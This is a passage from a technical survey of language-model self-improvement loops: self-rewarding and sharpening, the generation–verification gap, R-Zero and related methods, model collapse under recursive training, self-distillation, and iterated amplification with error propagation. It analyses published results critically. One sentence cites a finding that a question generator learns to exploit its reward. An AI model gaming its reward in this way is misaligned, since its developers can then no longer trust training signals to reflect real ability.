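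| 1 | 94.1% | 40.1% | 67.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 30.9% | 65.3% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 100% | 16.7% | 58.4% | 88.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 3.9% | 51.9% | 63.6% |

Accuracy peaks after one round because it rises quickly on the easier questions and falls slowly on the harder ones. It then approaches 50%, the share of questions on which the most likely answer is right. Pass@8, shown in the last column, falls from the start.

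Sharpening therefore helps only where likely answers tend to be right. Huang and colleagues tested sharpening by drawing 50 answers per question and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this often beat greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step. They then trained some of the models on answers selected this way, and performance improved again.

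### The cost of finding the most likely answer

A model can't list all its possible answers, so a training run has to find y\* by sampling. The difficulty depends on the coverage coefficient

C_cov = E[1/π_base(y\*(x)|x)]

where the average is over prompts. Huang and colleagues prove that training on best-of-N answers succeeds with a total number of samples of order

C_cov · ln|Π| · ln(1/δ) / (δε²)

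This assumes that the model class Π can represent the best-of-N distribution. They also prove that, for the hardest model classes, any method that only samples from the starting model and reads its probabilities needs nearly as many samples. The number of answers sampled per prompt is of order C_cov/ε. If each token of the most likely answer has a 90% probability, a 10-token answer needs about 29 samples at ε = 0.1, and a 100-token answer needs about 380,000.

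This requirement is less strict in two cases. Greedy decoding returns y\* whenever its probability exceeds one half, so δ need not be small. Sometimes an answer almost as likely as y\* is enough, and Huang and colleagues show that finding one requires much weaker coverage. When the model class has a helpful structure, reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid the coverage condition, which makes the search easier but leaves y\* as the target.

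Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, extend the analysis to T rounds with n pairs each. They bound the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top answer a probability of at most 1 − δ. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound is

(1/(γδ√n)) · [ 1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2) ]

Here κ₀ is the starting model's coverage coefficient, c is the lowest probability that any round's model gives its top answer on any prompt, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up. The second term in the brackets shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, and that this explains why self-rewarding works.

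The formula doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c. The second term is therefore no larger than the first even after one round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound.

The remaining term is also large. For 100-token answers with a 90% chance per token, γ = 1 and δ = ½, the bound is 4.7 with Yuan and colleagues' 6,942 pairs, even after unlimited rounds. Since a share can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out until each round has about 150,000 pairs, or 5.7 billion for 200-token answers.

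Even an informative bound would apply only to the model's confidence, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer would satisfy it. Fu and colleagues also cite Yuan and colleagues' experiment as an example of early gains followed by a plateau, but the gains in that experiment were 5.4 and 5.1 points, which is not a plateau.

### How much better models check than answer

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model could gain from its own judgements. They drew 128 answers per question from models without instruction tuning and had each model judge each of its own answers once. Their generation–verification gap is the rise in accuracy from keeping only the answers that passed. Apart from side effects of the training, one round of training on those answers should add no more than this gap.

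| Task | Model | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K school mathematics | Qwen-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 26.2% | 0.2 |
| | Qwen-1.5, 7 billion | 53.2% | 4.1 |
| | Qwen-1.5, 72 billion | 74.6% | 3.6 |
| Trivia questions | Qwen-2, 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 |
| Sudoku on a 4 × 4 grid | Qwen-2, 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| | Qwen-2, 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Models gain almost nothing from judging their own trivia answers, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. Sudoku solutions are easy to check in principle, but only the largest models could take advantage of this. The gap therefore depends on what the model has learned as well as on the task.

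Song and colleagues then trained four Qwen-1.5 models for several rounds, each on answers it had written and approved itself. The gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models gained more in the first round than the gap could account for, because they had also learned to write answers in the required format. Someone looking only at benchmark scores could have mistaken this extra gain for better reasoning.

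The chance of finding a right answer among a few samples rose with each round, but the chance among many samples fell. Sharpening should produce this pattern when some of the answers a model favours are wrong.

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats self-improvement as a curve over time. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of the model's ordinary answers. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the same average for the best-of-N answers the model itself selects. Training minimizes U_v.

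A simple assumption shows what saturation would look like. Write G for the gap U_s − U_v, and suppose that U_s falls at a rate aG and U_v at a slower rate bG. Then

G(t) = G(0) exp(−(a − b)t)

U_s(t) = U_s(0) − [a/(a − b)] · G(0) · [1 − exp(−(a − b)t)]

Solver uncertainty approaches a plateau exponentially. If a − b is 0.5 per round, 78% of the total improvement comes in the first three rounds, which resembles the fast saturation in Song and colleagues' runs. But a curve of this form can only flatten, and it measures certainty, not accuracy. In the sharpening example, the model grows more certain every round while its accuracy falls from the second round on.

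### Fifteen rounds and more

Some newer loops also generate their own tasks. R-Zero, from 2025, trains a Questioner to write problems and a Solver to answer them. The Solver answers each problem several times, and its most frequent answer serves as the label. If a share p of the answers agrees with that label, the Questioner's reward is

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. With eight answers, the reward is highest when four agree and zero when all eight do. This steers the loop toward questions at the edge of the Solver's ability, but there the most frequent answer is also least reliable. When that answer is wrong, training reinforces the error.

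In Absolute Zero, also from 2025, a single model proposes and solves programming tasks, and a code interpreter checks the answers. R-Diverse, a 2026 successor to R-Zero, is designed to keep the generated questions varied.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran these methods and three others for 15 rounds each. All six runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

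| Method | Best accuracy | Best round | Accuracy after round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 42.99% | 4 | 28.93% |
| STaR, which trains on the model's own successful solutions | 45.43% | 9 | 36.37% |
| SPIN | 47.55% | 7 | 37.41% |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27% | 9 | 41.58% |
| R-Zero | 48.74% | 9 | 44.32% |
| R-Diverse | 49.91% | 8 | 45.47% |

Every method got worse after its peak, by 4 to 14 points. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH also fell, from 45.2% in round 5 to 37.8% in round 15. On programming problems, Qwen3-4B fell from 59.1% in round 6 to 51.7%. A developer who stopped any of these runs after three rounds would have seen no decline.

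The basic loop also lost variety. Between rounds 4 and 15, its pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of distinct correct solutions in eight attempts fell from 2.6 to 1.4 per problem. But pass@8 had risen slightly before the peak. In a case like the two-answer example, sharpening alone can't produce such a rise, so the early rounds probably also taught the model something else, perhaps the answer format.

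These results need some caution, partly because all the runs come from one group, which was testing rival methods against its own. In the group's main comparison, the untrained model scores 68% on MATH, well above the best score in any of the 15-round runs, so the two evaluations must differ. The group also describes the basic loop inconsistently, calling it R-Zero in one passage and treating it in another as a separate method that checks answers against the ground truth.

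Wang and colleagues explain the decline by a shortage of new material. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's questions and answers. They then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text, in nats per token. If the small model fits perfectly, this learnable information gain equals

C_t = KL(p_t ‖ p_{t−1}) + H(p_t) − H(p_{t−1})

where p_t is the distribution of text in round t and H is its entropy. C_t is zero when two rounds produce the same distribution. In all six runs, it fell below a tenth of its first value between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked.

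This makes C_t a useful warning, but a model may still have more to learn when C_t is zero. It could see the same kind of text twice and still need the second round to absorb it. Stopping after two consecutive low values of C_t gave an average accuracy of 46.3%, compared with 39.0% after round 15. Stopping when accuracy on held-out problems no longer rose gave 47.0%, but this method requires labelled problems.

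Other studies that Wang and colleagues review also found long runs stalling or reversing, and suggest different causes. Bailey and colleagues (2026) blame a question generator that learns to exploit its reward. Pu and colleagues (2026) find that the filter deciding which tasks enter training affects stability more than the reward does.

Loops that don't change the model's weights can run longer, but they are weaker evidence about training. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Each of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds, and the model could declare itself finished at any point.

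In 31 runs, the model signaled that it was finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in every run, within ten rounds, whereas GPT-4o did so in one of nine runs. Stroganov extended one GPT-4o run to 101 rounds, and the model still had not signaled that it was finished. The prompt in that run stayed at 200 to 300 words, and many edits only replaced one adjective with another.

The two Claude models rejected about 70% of their drafts and tested each round in 14 to 18 conversations. GPT-4o rejected 4% and tested each round in about three conversations. When a model stopped in this experiment therefore seems to reflect how critically it reviews its work. Stopping doesn't show that the model reached a limit, and the GPT-4o run shows that a loop can continue long after its changes stop making a difference.

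In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B for up to 20 improvement cycles on each of 189 tasks. Average quality rose from 0.67 to 0.80 in programming and from 0.69 to 0.81 in mathematics, but only from 0.68 to 0.70 in truthfulness, where answers are harder to check. The paper gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, so its results are weak evidence of where gains end.

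### What an exact checker changes

Reinforcement learning against exact checkers has sustained improvement for much longer, as in R1-Zero's roughly 650 rounds of sampling. The model generated its own answers, but external checkers graded them, so the result doesn't show that self-generated answers alone can sustain progress.

Wang and colleagues state the difference as a theorem. Let X be the ability that the model is supposed to acquire and P_t its weights after round t, and treat both as random variables. In a closed loop, the next weights depend only on the current weights and on random noise unrelated to X. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

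I(P_{t+1}; X) ≤ I(P_t; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. However many rounds the loop runs, its weights can't come to contain more information about X.

This limit is weaker than it sounds. Weights can contain the information needed to solve a problem without the model being able to solve it, much as the rules of chess determine perfect play without making anyone a good player. A closed loop could in principle raise accuracy from 10% to 90% without violating the inequality, which doesn't set a point at which gains must stop.

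The theorem's assumption fails when a checker grades the answers, because its verdicts depend on the right answers. A right-or-wrong verdict carries the most information, one bit, when the model is right half the time. It carries 0.08 bits on average at a 1% success rate, and none at 0% or 100%. R1-Zero's training generated about 5.3 million verdicts, so the checker could have supplied millions of bits of outside information, while a model that judges its own answers adds none, however many it grades.

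The checker also changes the limit that training approaches. In the sharpening example, if right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, still with β = 1 and a moving reference, average accuracy rises from 62.5% to 80%, 91%, 97% and 99% over four exact rounds. With self-judging, it ended at 52%. On the harder half, training with the checker favors the right answer even if it didn't start out as the most likely one.

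A solution still has to appear in the model's samples. A 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues cite, found that reinforcement learning with checkers mainly strengthens solutions the base model can already produce.

Song and colleagues' experiments show how accurate the outside signal has to be. When they filtered the 7-billion-parameter model's answers with ground-truth labels, the chance that at least one of its many samples was right no longer fell over the rounds. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the filter, that chance still fell, because the stronger model also accepted some wrong answers and training concentrated the smaller model's answers on them.

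Exact checking doesn't always prevent a decline, though. If Wang and colleagues' basic loop did use ground-truth answers, it had the best labels and still declined the most. They also cite a 2026 study by Lin, which found that performance rose and then collapsed in reinforcement learning on code, and that stopping early recovered part of the lost performance.

Adding problems from outside the loop can help a model even when it isn't given the solutions. Wang and colleagues' own method stops the closed loop when C_t stays low, at which point their model averaged 53.6% on seven mathematics tests. They then added problems from public collections, discarded the published solutions and had the model generate and check its own, and the average rose to 55.7%.

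## Repeated training on a model's own outputs

The self-judging loops in the previous section selected which answers to train on. Without that selection, each model learns to imitate samples from the one before it. The limit theorem for this process predicts severe degradation, but a short run may show none.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the degradation caused by repeatedly training a model on its own outputs. A collapsing model first loses rare events and later produces almost the same thing every time. Papers on this subject call each round of training a generation.

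Shumailov and colleagues prove collapse in two simple settings. In the first, the model is a table of word frequencies, and each generation recounts the frequencies in a fixed number of samples from the previous table. A word that is missing from one sample can never return, so with probability 1 only one word eventually remains. In the second, each generation fits a normal distribution to samples from the previous one. The variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original data grows without limit. They point out that such claims mostly concern infinitely many generations, while their experiments run for only a few.

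### How slowly the theorem takes effect

The maximum-likelihood estimate of a variance divides the sum of squared deviations by the sample size n, which makes it slightly too small on average. Each refit therefore multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, and after k generations

E[σ_k²] = (1 − 1/n)^k σ₀²

With n = 1,000, the variance falls by 0.3% after three generations and by half after about 693. The theorem instead uses the unbiased estimate, which divides by n − 1 and keeps the expected variance constant. The variance in a typical run still shrinks by about 0.1% per generation, but a few runs with very large variances keep the average from falling.

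A three-generation test would almost certainly miss this. Random error changes the variance by about 4.5% in each refit, or nearly 8% over three. A researcher would have to average about 2,700 independent runs for a loss of 0.3% to be two standard errors from zero.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, bound the speed of collapse. The probability that the standard deviation still exceeds ε after k generations is at most

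(σ₀/ε) exp(−k/(4n − 1))

For n = 1,000 and ε equal to half the original standard deviation, this bound is vacuous for the first 2,770 generations. In a typical run, the standard deviation falls to ε in about 1,400 generations.

Rare words disappear much faster. If a word appears m times in the original data, Suresh and colleagues show that it survives k generations with probability at least

1 − exp(−m g_k), where g₁ = 1 and g_{k+1} = 1 − exp(−g_k)

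| Appearances in the original data | Survives 1 generation | 3 generations | 10 generations | 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | practically 100% | practically 100% | practically 100% | 86% |

A short test can therefore detect collapse if it counts how many rare words survive. Out of 1,000 words that each appear once, about 374 should remain after three generations, give or take 15. The count can be compared with this figure, so no other run is needed.

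### Why language models degrade sooner

Much of what a language model learns appears rarely in its training data, so even a huge dataset may contain only a few examples of a particular phrase or fact. The relevant sample size for that phrase or fact is the number of those examples, not the size of the whole dataset.

Developers also rarely sample from the model's exact distribution. They often use a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely. For a normal distribution, sampling at temperature τ multiplies the variance by τ. At τ = 0.8, three generations remove 49% of the variance instead of 0.3%, and a larger sample doesn't reduce this loss.

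Shumailov and colleagues add two sources of error. A network may be unable to represent the distribution, and training may not find the best fit. They tested the combined effect of all the sources by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. Each model then continued passages from the original text, using a search that favours the most probable continuations, and the next model trained on those continuations.

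The first model had a perplexity of 34 on the original task. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse in later generations when none of the original data remained in the training set. When a random 10% of it remained, perplexity worsened only slightly. By generation nine, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

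### Keeping the old data

In all these examples, new samples replace the old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare this with adding the new samples to everything collected so far. In each generation, they trained new small language models from scratch on children's stories. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, in nats per token.

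| Model and sampling temperature | First model | Fourth model, data accumulated | Fourth model, data replaced | Tenth model, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 design, 126 million, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – |

Replacing the data caused visible damage within three generations, especially at the low temperature. With accumulation, the loss fell slightly, probably because one pass over a larger dataset includes more gradient steps. Dataset size doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods. When the researchers replaced the data but generated enough to match the size of the accumulated dataset, the small GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18.

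Linear regression shows why keeping the data helps. Suppose each generation labels T inputs of dimension d with the previous model's predictions plus noise of variance σ². The first model has an expected error of c = σ²d/(T − d − 1), and the n-th model has

replacing: c · n

accumulating: c · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) ≤ c · π²/6

With accumulation, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it is added, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. A third option is to discard the old data but draw i times as many samples for the i-th model, which adds 1/i to the squared error.

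| Error relative to the first model | Fourth model | Tenth model | Hundredth model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing, fixed sample size | 4 | 10 | 100 | infinite |
| Replacing, growing sample size | 2.08 | 2.93 | 5.19 | infinite |
| Accumulating | 1.42 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

With accumulation, about two thirds of the eventual added error is present by the fourth model, so in this case we can learn a lot about the limit from a short run. The formula is less accurate for language models. It predicts that the added error under replacement triples between the fourth and tenth models, but in GPT-2 at temperature 1.0 it did not quite double. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) argues that the same limit applies well beyond linear regression.

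Discarding the old data is also safe if the samples grow fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how fast they must grow. In the normal-distribution example, a typical run loses about 1/n_k of its variance in generation k, where n_k is that generation's sample size. The sum of these fractions over all generations is finite if n_k grows as k² but not if it grows as k. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that, for normal distributions and linear regression, collapse occurs with probability 1 unless the samples grow fast enough or the old data stay in the training set.

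The results on mixing real and synthetic data look less reassuring. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) finds that developers have to choose the synthetic amount carefully to stay near the original distribution. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, show that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a larger dataset from improving the model. They study a single round of linear regression in which a share p of the data follows a slightly wrong rule. As the dataset grows, the error levels off near

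p² × mismatch

where the mismatch is the average squared difference between the right and wrong rules' predictions.

This limit concerns the size of the dataset, and at p = 1% the dataset must be very large to approach it. If the mismatch equals the noise variance, the floor is 0.0001 times that variance. The ordinary error from limited data is about d/n times the noise variance, so it falls to the floor only at 10,000 samples per dimension. If half the data is synthetic, it reaches the floor at four samples per dimension.

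Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that the error grows without bound, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that more data stop helping. They therefore seem to disagree about whether real data prevent collapse. Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but it doesn't ensure that more data help. The hundredth model in the table has a hundred times as much data as the first and a larger error.

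A guarantee can also be more robust to a model's own outputs if it fixes in advance how many examples are needed. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) studies a game in which an adversary reveals valid strings from an unknown language, mixed with the generator's own earlier outputs. The generator must eventually produce only new, valid strings. Replay does no harm if a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for every candidate language, and the number needed stays the same. If the number may differ between languages, replay makes the guarantee impossible in some cases.

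### Curation by preference

People often publish only the outputs they like. Some image generators offer four pictures and let the user pick one to enlarge, and the chosen pictures can end up in training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses this loop. In each round, the model produces K candidates, a user chooses one with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model trains on the chosen outputs. For large K, an exact round gives the same update as iterative DPO with a moving reference at β = 1. After t rounds, the model therefore matches the RLHF optimum for β = 1/t, although nobody trained a reward model or set a KL penalty.

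Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises every round by at least

(K − 1)/K · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max)

where r_max is the highest score. The gain is guaranteed only while the outputs still differ in score. In the limit, the expected reward reaches its maximum and the variance of the reward goes to zero, so the loop removes the diversity that drives it.

This can happen quickly. Suppose A scores one point higher than B and the first model produces each half the time.

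| Training data | Chance of A after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen from 2 candidates | 62% | 72% | 82% | 100% |
| Chosen from 4 candidates | 68% | 82% | 91% | 100% |
| Chosen from very many candidates | 73% | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| Half chosen from very many, half original data | 62% | 66% | 67% | 67% |

A three-round test would show which way this loop is heading, though the developer might see only that reward is rising and welcome it. Mixing in original data prevents full collapse, and in this example the model is already close to its limit after three rounds. The loop also amplifies the curators' biases. Ferbach and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, using a classifier's confidence to choose the samples.

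### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a student model learns to reproduce its teacher's predictions, then becomes the teacher for the next student. The teacher has no advantage over the student, unlike in iterated amplification, where the teacher can use copies of itself. Self-distillation also involves no random sampling, so the noise that causes model collapse doesn't build up.

Mobahi and colleagues proved in 2020 that each round of training a model on its own outputs strengthens the regularization. As Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarize the result, this reduces overfitting at first, but later the model underfits, and its predictions eventually shrink to zero.

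Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty λ on large coefficients, gives a simple version. Let s measure how much the data vary in some direction. Ridge regression multiplies the ordinary least-squares coefficient in that direction by

a = s / (s + λ)

The first fit multiplies the component along each direction by that direction's factor a. Each distillation with the same inputs and penalty multiplies it by a again, so after k distillations it has been multiplied by a^(k+1). Components along weak directions, where a is small, shrink much faster than those along strong ones.

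For example, suppose a strong direction has s = 50λ, a true coefficient of 1, and a least-squares estimate with noise variance 0.004, while a weak direction has s = λ, a true coefficient of 0, and an estimate with noise variance 0.2. The table shows the sum of the expected squared errors of the two coefficients.

| Distillations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
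| Error | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.117 | 1 |

Three rounds cut the error by more than 80%, but repeating indefinitely erases the signal. Raising the penalty λ in a single fit is less effective, because no value brings the error below 0.017. Repetition helps by widening the gap between how much the weak and strong directions shrink.

Pareek and colleagues showed in 2024 that several rounds can gain much more when each student also sees the original labels. If the student's target is ξ times the teacher's prediction plus 1 − ξ times the label, the first distillation gives

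(1 − ξ)a + ξa²

In the example, ξ = 2 sets the weak coefficient to zero and keeps 94% of the strong one, which gives an error of 0.007 after one round. Each further round adds another adjustable weight, so training can control the shrinkage in one more direction. Pareek and colleagues prove that in linear regression, several rounds can reduce the excess error of a single round by a factor as large as the number of input dimensions. But a developer needs held-out labels or knowledge of the noise to find good weights.

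Here, training a model on its own outputs helps for a few rounds, but the limit theorem shows that it does harm if repeated indefinitely. The theorem alone would give no reason to distil at all, and results from only three rounds might lead someone to continue for twenty.

### Compositionality over ten generations

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a similar rise and fall in language models. The researchers trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, with five random seeds per condition. In each generation, the current model generated 50,000 passages at temperature 0.8, and the researchers fine-tuned the original base model on those passages. Only the data passed from one generation to the next, so errors in the weights could not build up directly.

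Their main measure is compositionality, the rank correlation between how much sentences differ in meaning and how much they differ in grammatical form. They also used COGS, a test of whether a model can interpret new combinations of familiar words and structures. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2.

| | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 7 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
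| Compositionality, no filter | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Compositionality, quality filter | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| COGS accuracy, no filter | 34% | 36% | 39% | 35% | 28% | 21% |
| COGS accuracy, quality filter | 34% | 37% | 42% | 44% | 43% | 41% |
| Change in irregular verb forms, no filter | – | −3.1% | −11.2% | −21.6% | −30.4% | −42.7% |

For the quality filter, a larger model scored the passages on three tasks, such as whether a reader could answer questions from them, and the researchers kept the best 70%. Keeping a random 70% didn't help; compositionality was 0.33 after ten generations. Mistral also peaked in generation three, at 0.48, and ended at 0.47 with the quality filter.

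Guo and colleagues explain the rise with a theory of how human languages evolve. Learners simplify what they hear, which makes a language more regular, but without pressure to communicate, the language eventually loses useful distinctions. They argue that ordinary model collapse would cause only decline. The shape of the curve is weaker evidence than they suggest, because self-distillation and sharpening can also produce a rise and then a fall. They also started from artificial text that was already fully regular, to rule out that the rise came only from early generations cleaning up noise. In that test, compositionality rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. The difference between the quality filter and the random one is better support for their theory.

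A team that stopped after three generations would have drawn the wrong conclusions about a longer run. It would have reported higher compositionality and a five-point gain on COGS, and it would probably have dropped the quality filter as unnecessary, because compositionality did not yet differ significantly between the filters.

Tracking irregular verbs would have given a warning, because the model was already losing them in the first generation, starting with the least common. By generation three it was writing "wringed" for "wrung", while "went" mostly survived all ten generations. By generation ten, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

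What a three-generation test can show also depends on the sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, compositionality peaked in generation two, so the third score would have shown a decline. At 1.0, it was still rising in generation three and peaked in generation four.

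## Iterated amplification and distillation

Unlike self-distillation, iterated amplification gives the teacher an advantage over the student, because the teacher is a person who can consult several copies of the current model. Paul Christiano proposed the scheme for questions that nobody can answer or judge well alone, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a loop with two steps:

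1. **Amplification:** a person splits a question into subquestions, puts each one to a copy of the current model, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. **Distillation:** the model learns to give that answer directly, without the subquestions.

In the transit example, the person might ask about costs, risks and the needs of different passengers, then weigh the replies. No outside score defines a good answer, so the model has to learn the person's value judgements along with the facts. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines replies, and generates most of the training data in the person's place.

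Suppose the loop runs in separate rounds and every question has five subquestions. An untrained model gives no useful replies, so the first round only teaches it to imitate a person working alone. In the second round, the person puts the five subquestions to that trained model, and the model learns to imitate a team of 6. After four rounds it imitates a team of 156, and after six rounds a team of 3,906. Producing each new training answer still requires only one person and five replies from the model.

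### The tree at the limit

The limit of this process is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), in which a person can consult a machine that answers exactly as that person would with access to the same machine. Expanding this definition gives an unbounded tree of people consulting one another. A commenter on Christiano's post *Humans consulting HCH* pointed out that each further level needs another training process, so reaching the limit would take infinitely many.

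The argument for alignment is an induction over rounds. If the current model is aligned and both steps preserve alignment, the next model is aligned. For amplification, this means a person with aligned assistants must give aligned answers. The team must also do better than a single copy, but the improvement need not be efficient. Christiano and colleagues note that ten copies that do 10% better than one still provide a useful training signal.

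Distillation requires the new model to reproduce the team's answers on every kind of question that will come up in later rounds, including the subquestions. Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, adds that any parts of the system that don't learn, such as a search procedure, must also preserve alignment.

If the model reproduced the team's answers exactly, the induction would work for any number of rounds. A real model reproduces them only approximately, so the outcome depends on whether small errors shrink or grow over successive rounds.

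### How errors spread through the tree

A tree with five subquestions per question and three levels of splitting has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 nodes. If each node independently introduces an error 1% of the time, all 156 are right with probability 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%.

A wrong subanswer doesn't always spoil the answer above it, since it may not matter or the person may notice it. Let q be the chance that it does, and let e_k be the error rate for questions with k levels of splitting below them. Then e₀ = 0.01 and

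e_{k+1} = 1 − 0.99 (1 − q e_k)⁵

| Chance q that a wrong subanswer spoils the answer above | Top answer wrong, one level | Three levels | Five levels | Unlimited levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.9% | 79% | practically 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 3.5% | 22% | 72% | 96% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 5.7% | 15% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

As long as errors are rare, each level multiplies the inherited error by about 5q. If q is below 20%, the error rate stays low no matter how deep the tree is, but if q is well above 20%, almost every answer ends up wrong. A test with one level of splitting might not show which case applies, because error rates of 1.5% and 3.5% are hard to tell apart on 200 questions, even though they lead to error rates of 2% and 96% in the limit of a deep tree.

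Checking subanswers lowers q, the chance that a wrong subanswer spoils the answer above it. If q is 1 without checking, a person who catches nine in ten wrong subanswers cuts the error rate at three levels from 79% to 1.9%.

Redundancy lowers the 1% instead. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model the same question repeatedly until one answer leads every other by k votes. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other, the winning answer is right with probability

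1 / (1 + [(1 − p)/p]^k)

With p = 99% and a lead of two votes, there is a 98% chance that all 156 nodes are right, and each node uses 2.04 votes on average. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. In this tree, it rises by about one vote for every three levels of splitting.

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate call to a small OpenAI model for each move. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a run without voting would almost certainly include a mistake. The formula gives a 35% chance of a run with no mistakes for a lead of two votes and 99.9% for a lead of three. They used three, and the system made no mistakes. However, the prompt supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and nobody distilled the result into a new model.

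Voting works less well when the copies make the same mistakes. In the Hanoi experiment, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong and badly formatted replies reduced this correlation.

Copies of one distilled model have identical weights, so shared errors are a serious concern for amplification. If one question in a thousand misleads every copy, no amount of voting can get all 156 nodes right more than 86% of the time. Voting also cannot correct a value judgement that every copy has learned wrongly.

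### The 2018 and 2021 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on five puzzles with known answers. In one, the model is given a rule that rearranges 64 items and must predict where an item ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find the position after 40 applications, one can ask for the position after 20 and then ask again from there. Five halvings are enough for any question in this task, so the model can learn it without anything close to an unbounded tree of questions.

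A short program took the person's place and made between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, whereas supervised learning from correct answers required tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as supervised learning, using about twice as much computation per question. This supports the idea that learning to split a problem can take far fewer examples than learning to solve it, but it doesn't show that people can split real problems this way.

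The experiment also showed how errors pass from one level to the next. On the rearrangement task, the model first learned to handle two and three applications, which the program could work out without the model, and then higher numbers in order. At each depth, the program and its copies were slightly less accurate than the model had been one level down, because they needed several correct subanswers. The model was even less accurate because it was imitating them.

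Amplification and distillation ran in parallel rather than in separate rounds, so the model kept training on easy questions while it learned harder ones. This probably helped, because its answers to easy questions could become more accurate before many harder answers depended on them. A developer who runs a few separate rounds and trains only on each round's new questions would lose this benefit.

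In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei called this work preliminary, like their earlier work on debate, and said they planned to try more realistic problems. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) did so in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, using real people and versions of GPT-3. A program cut each book into passages. The model summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary remained. People wrote or compared summaries for individual steps, so they did not need to read the whole book. Collecting the same kind of data on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

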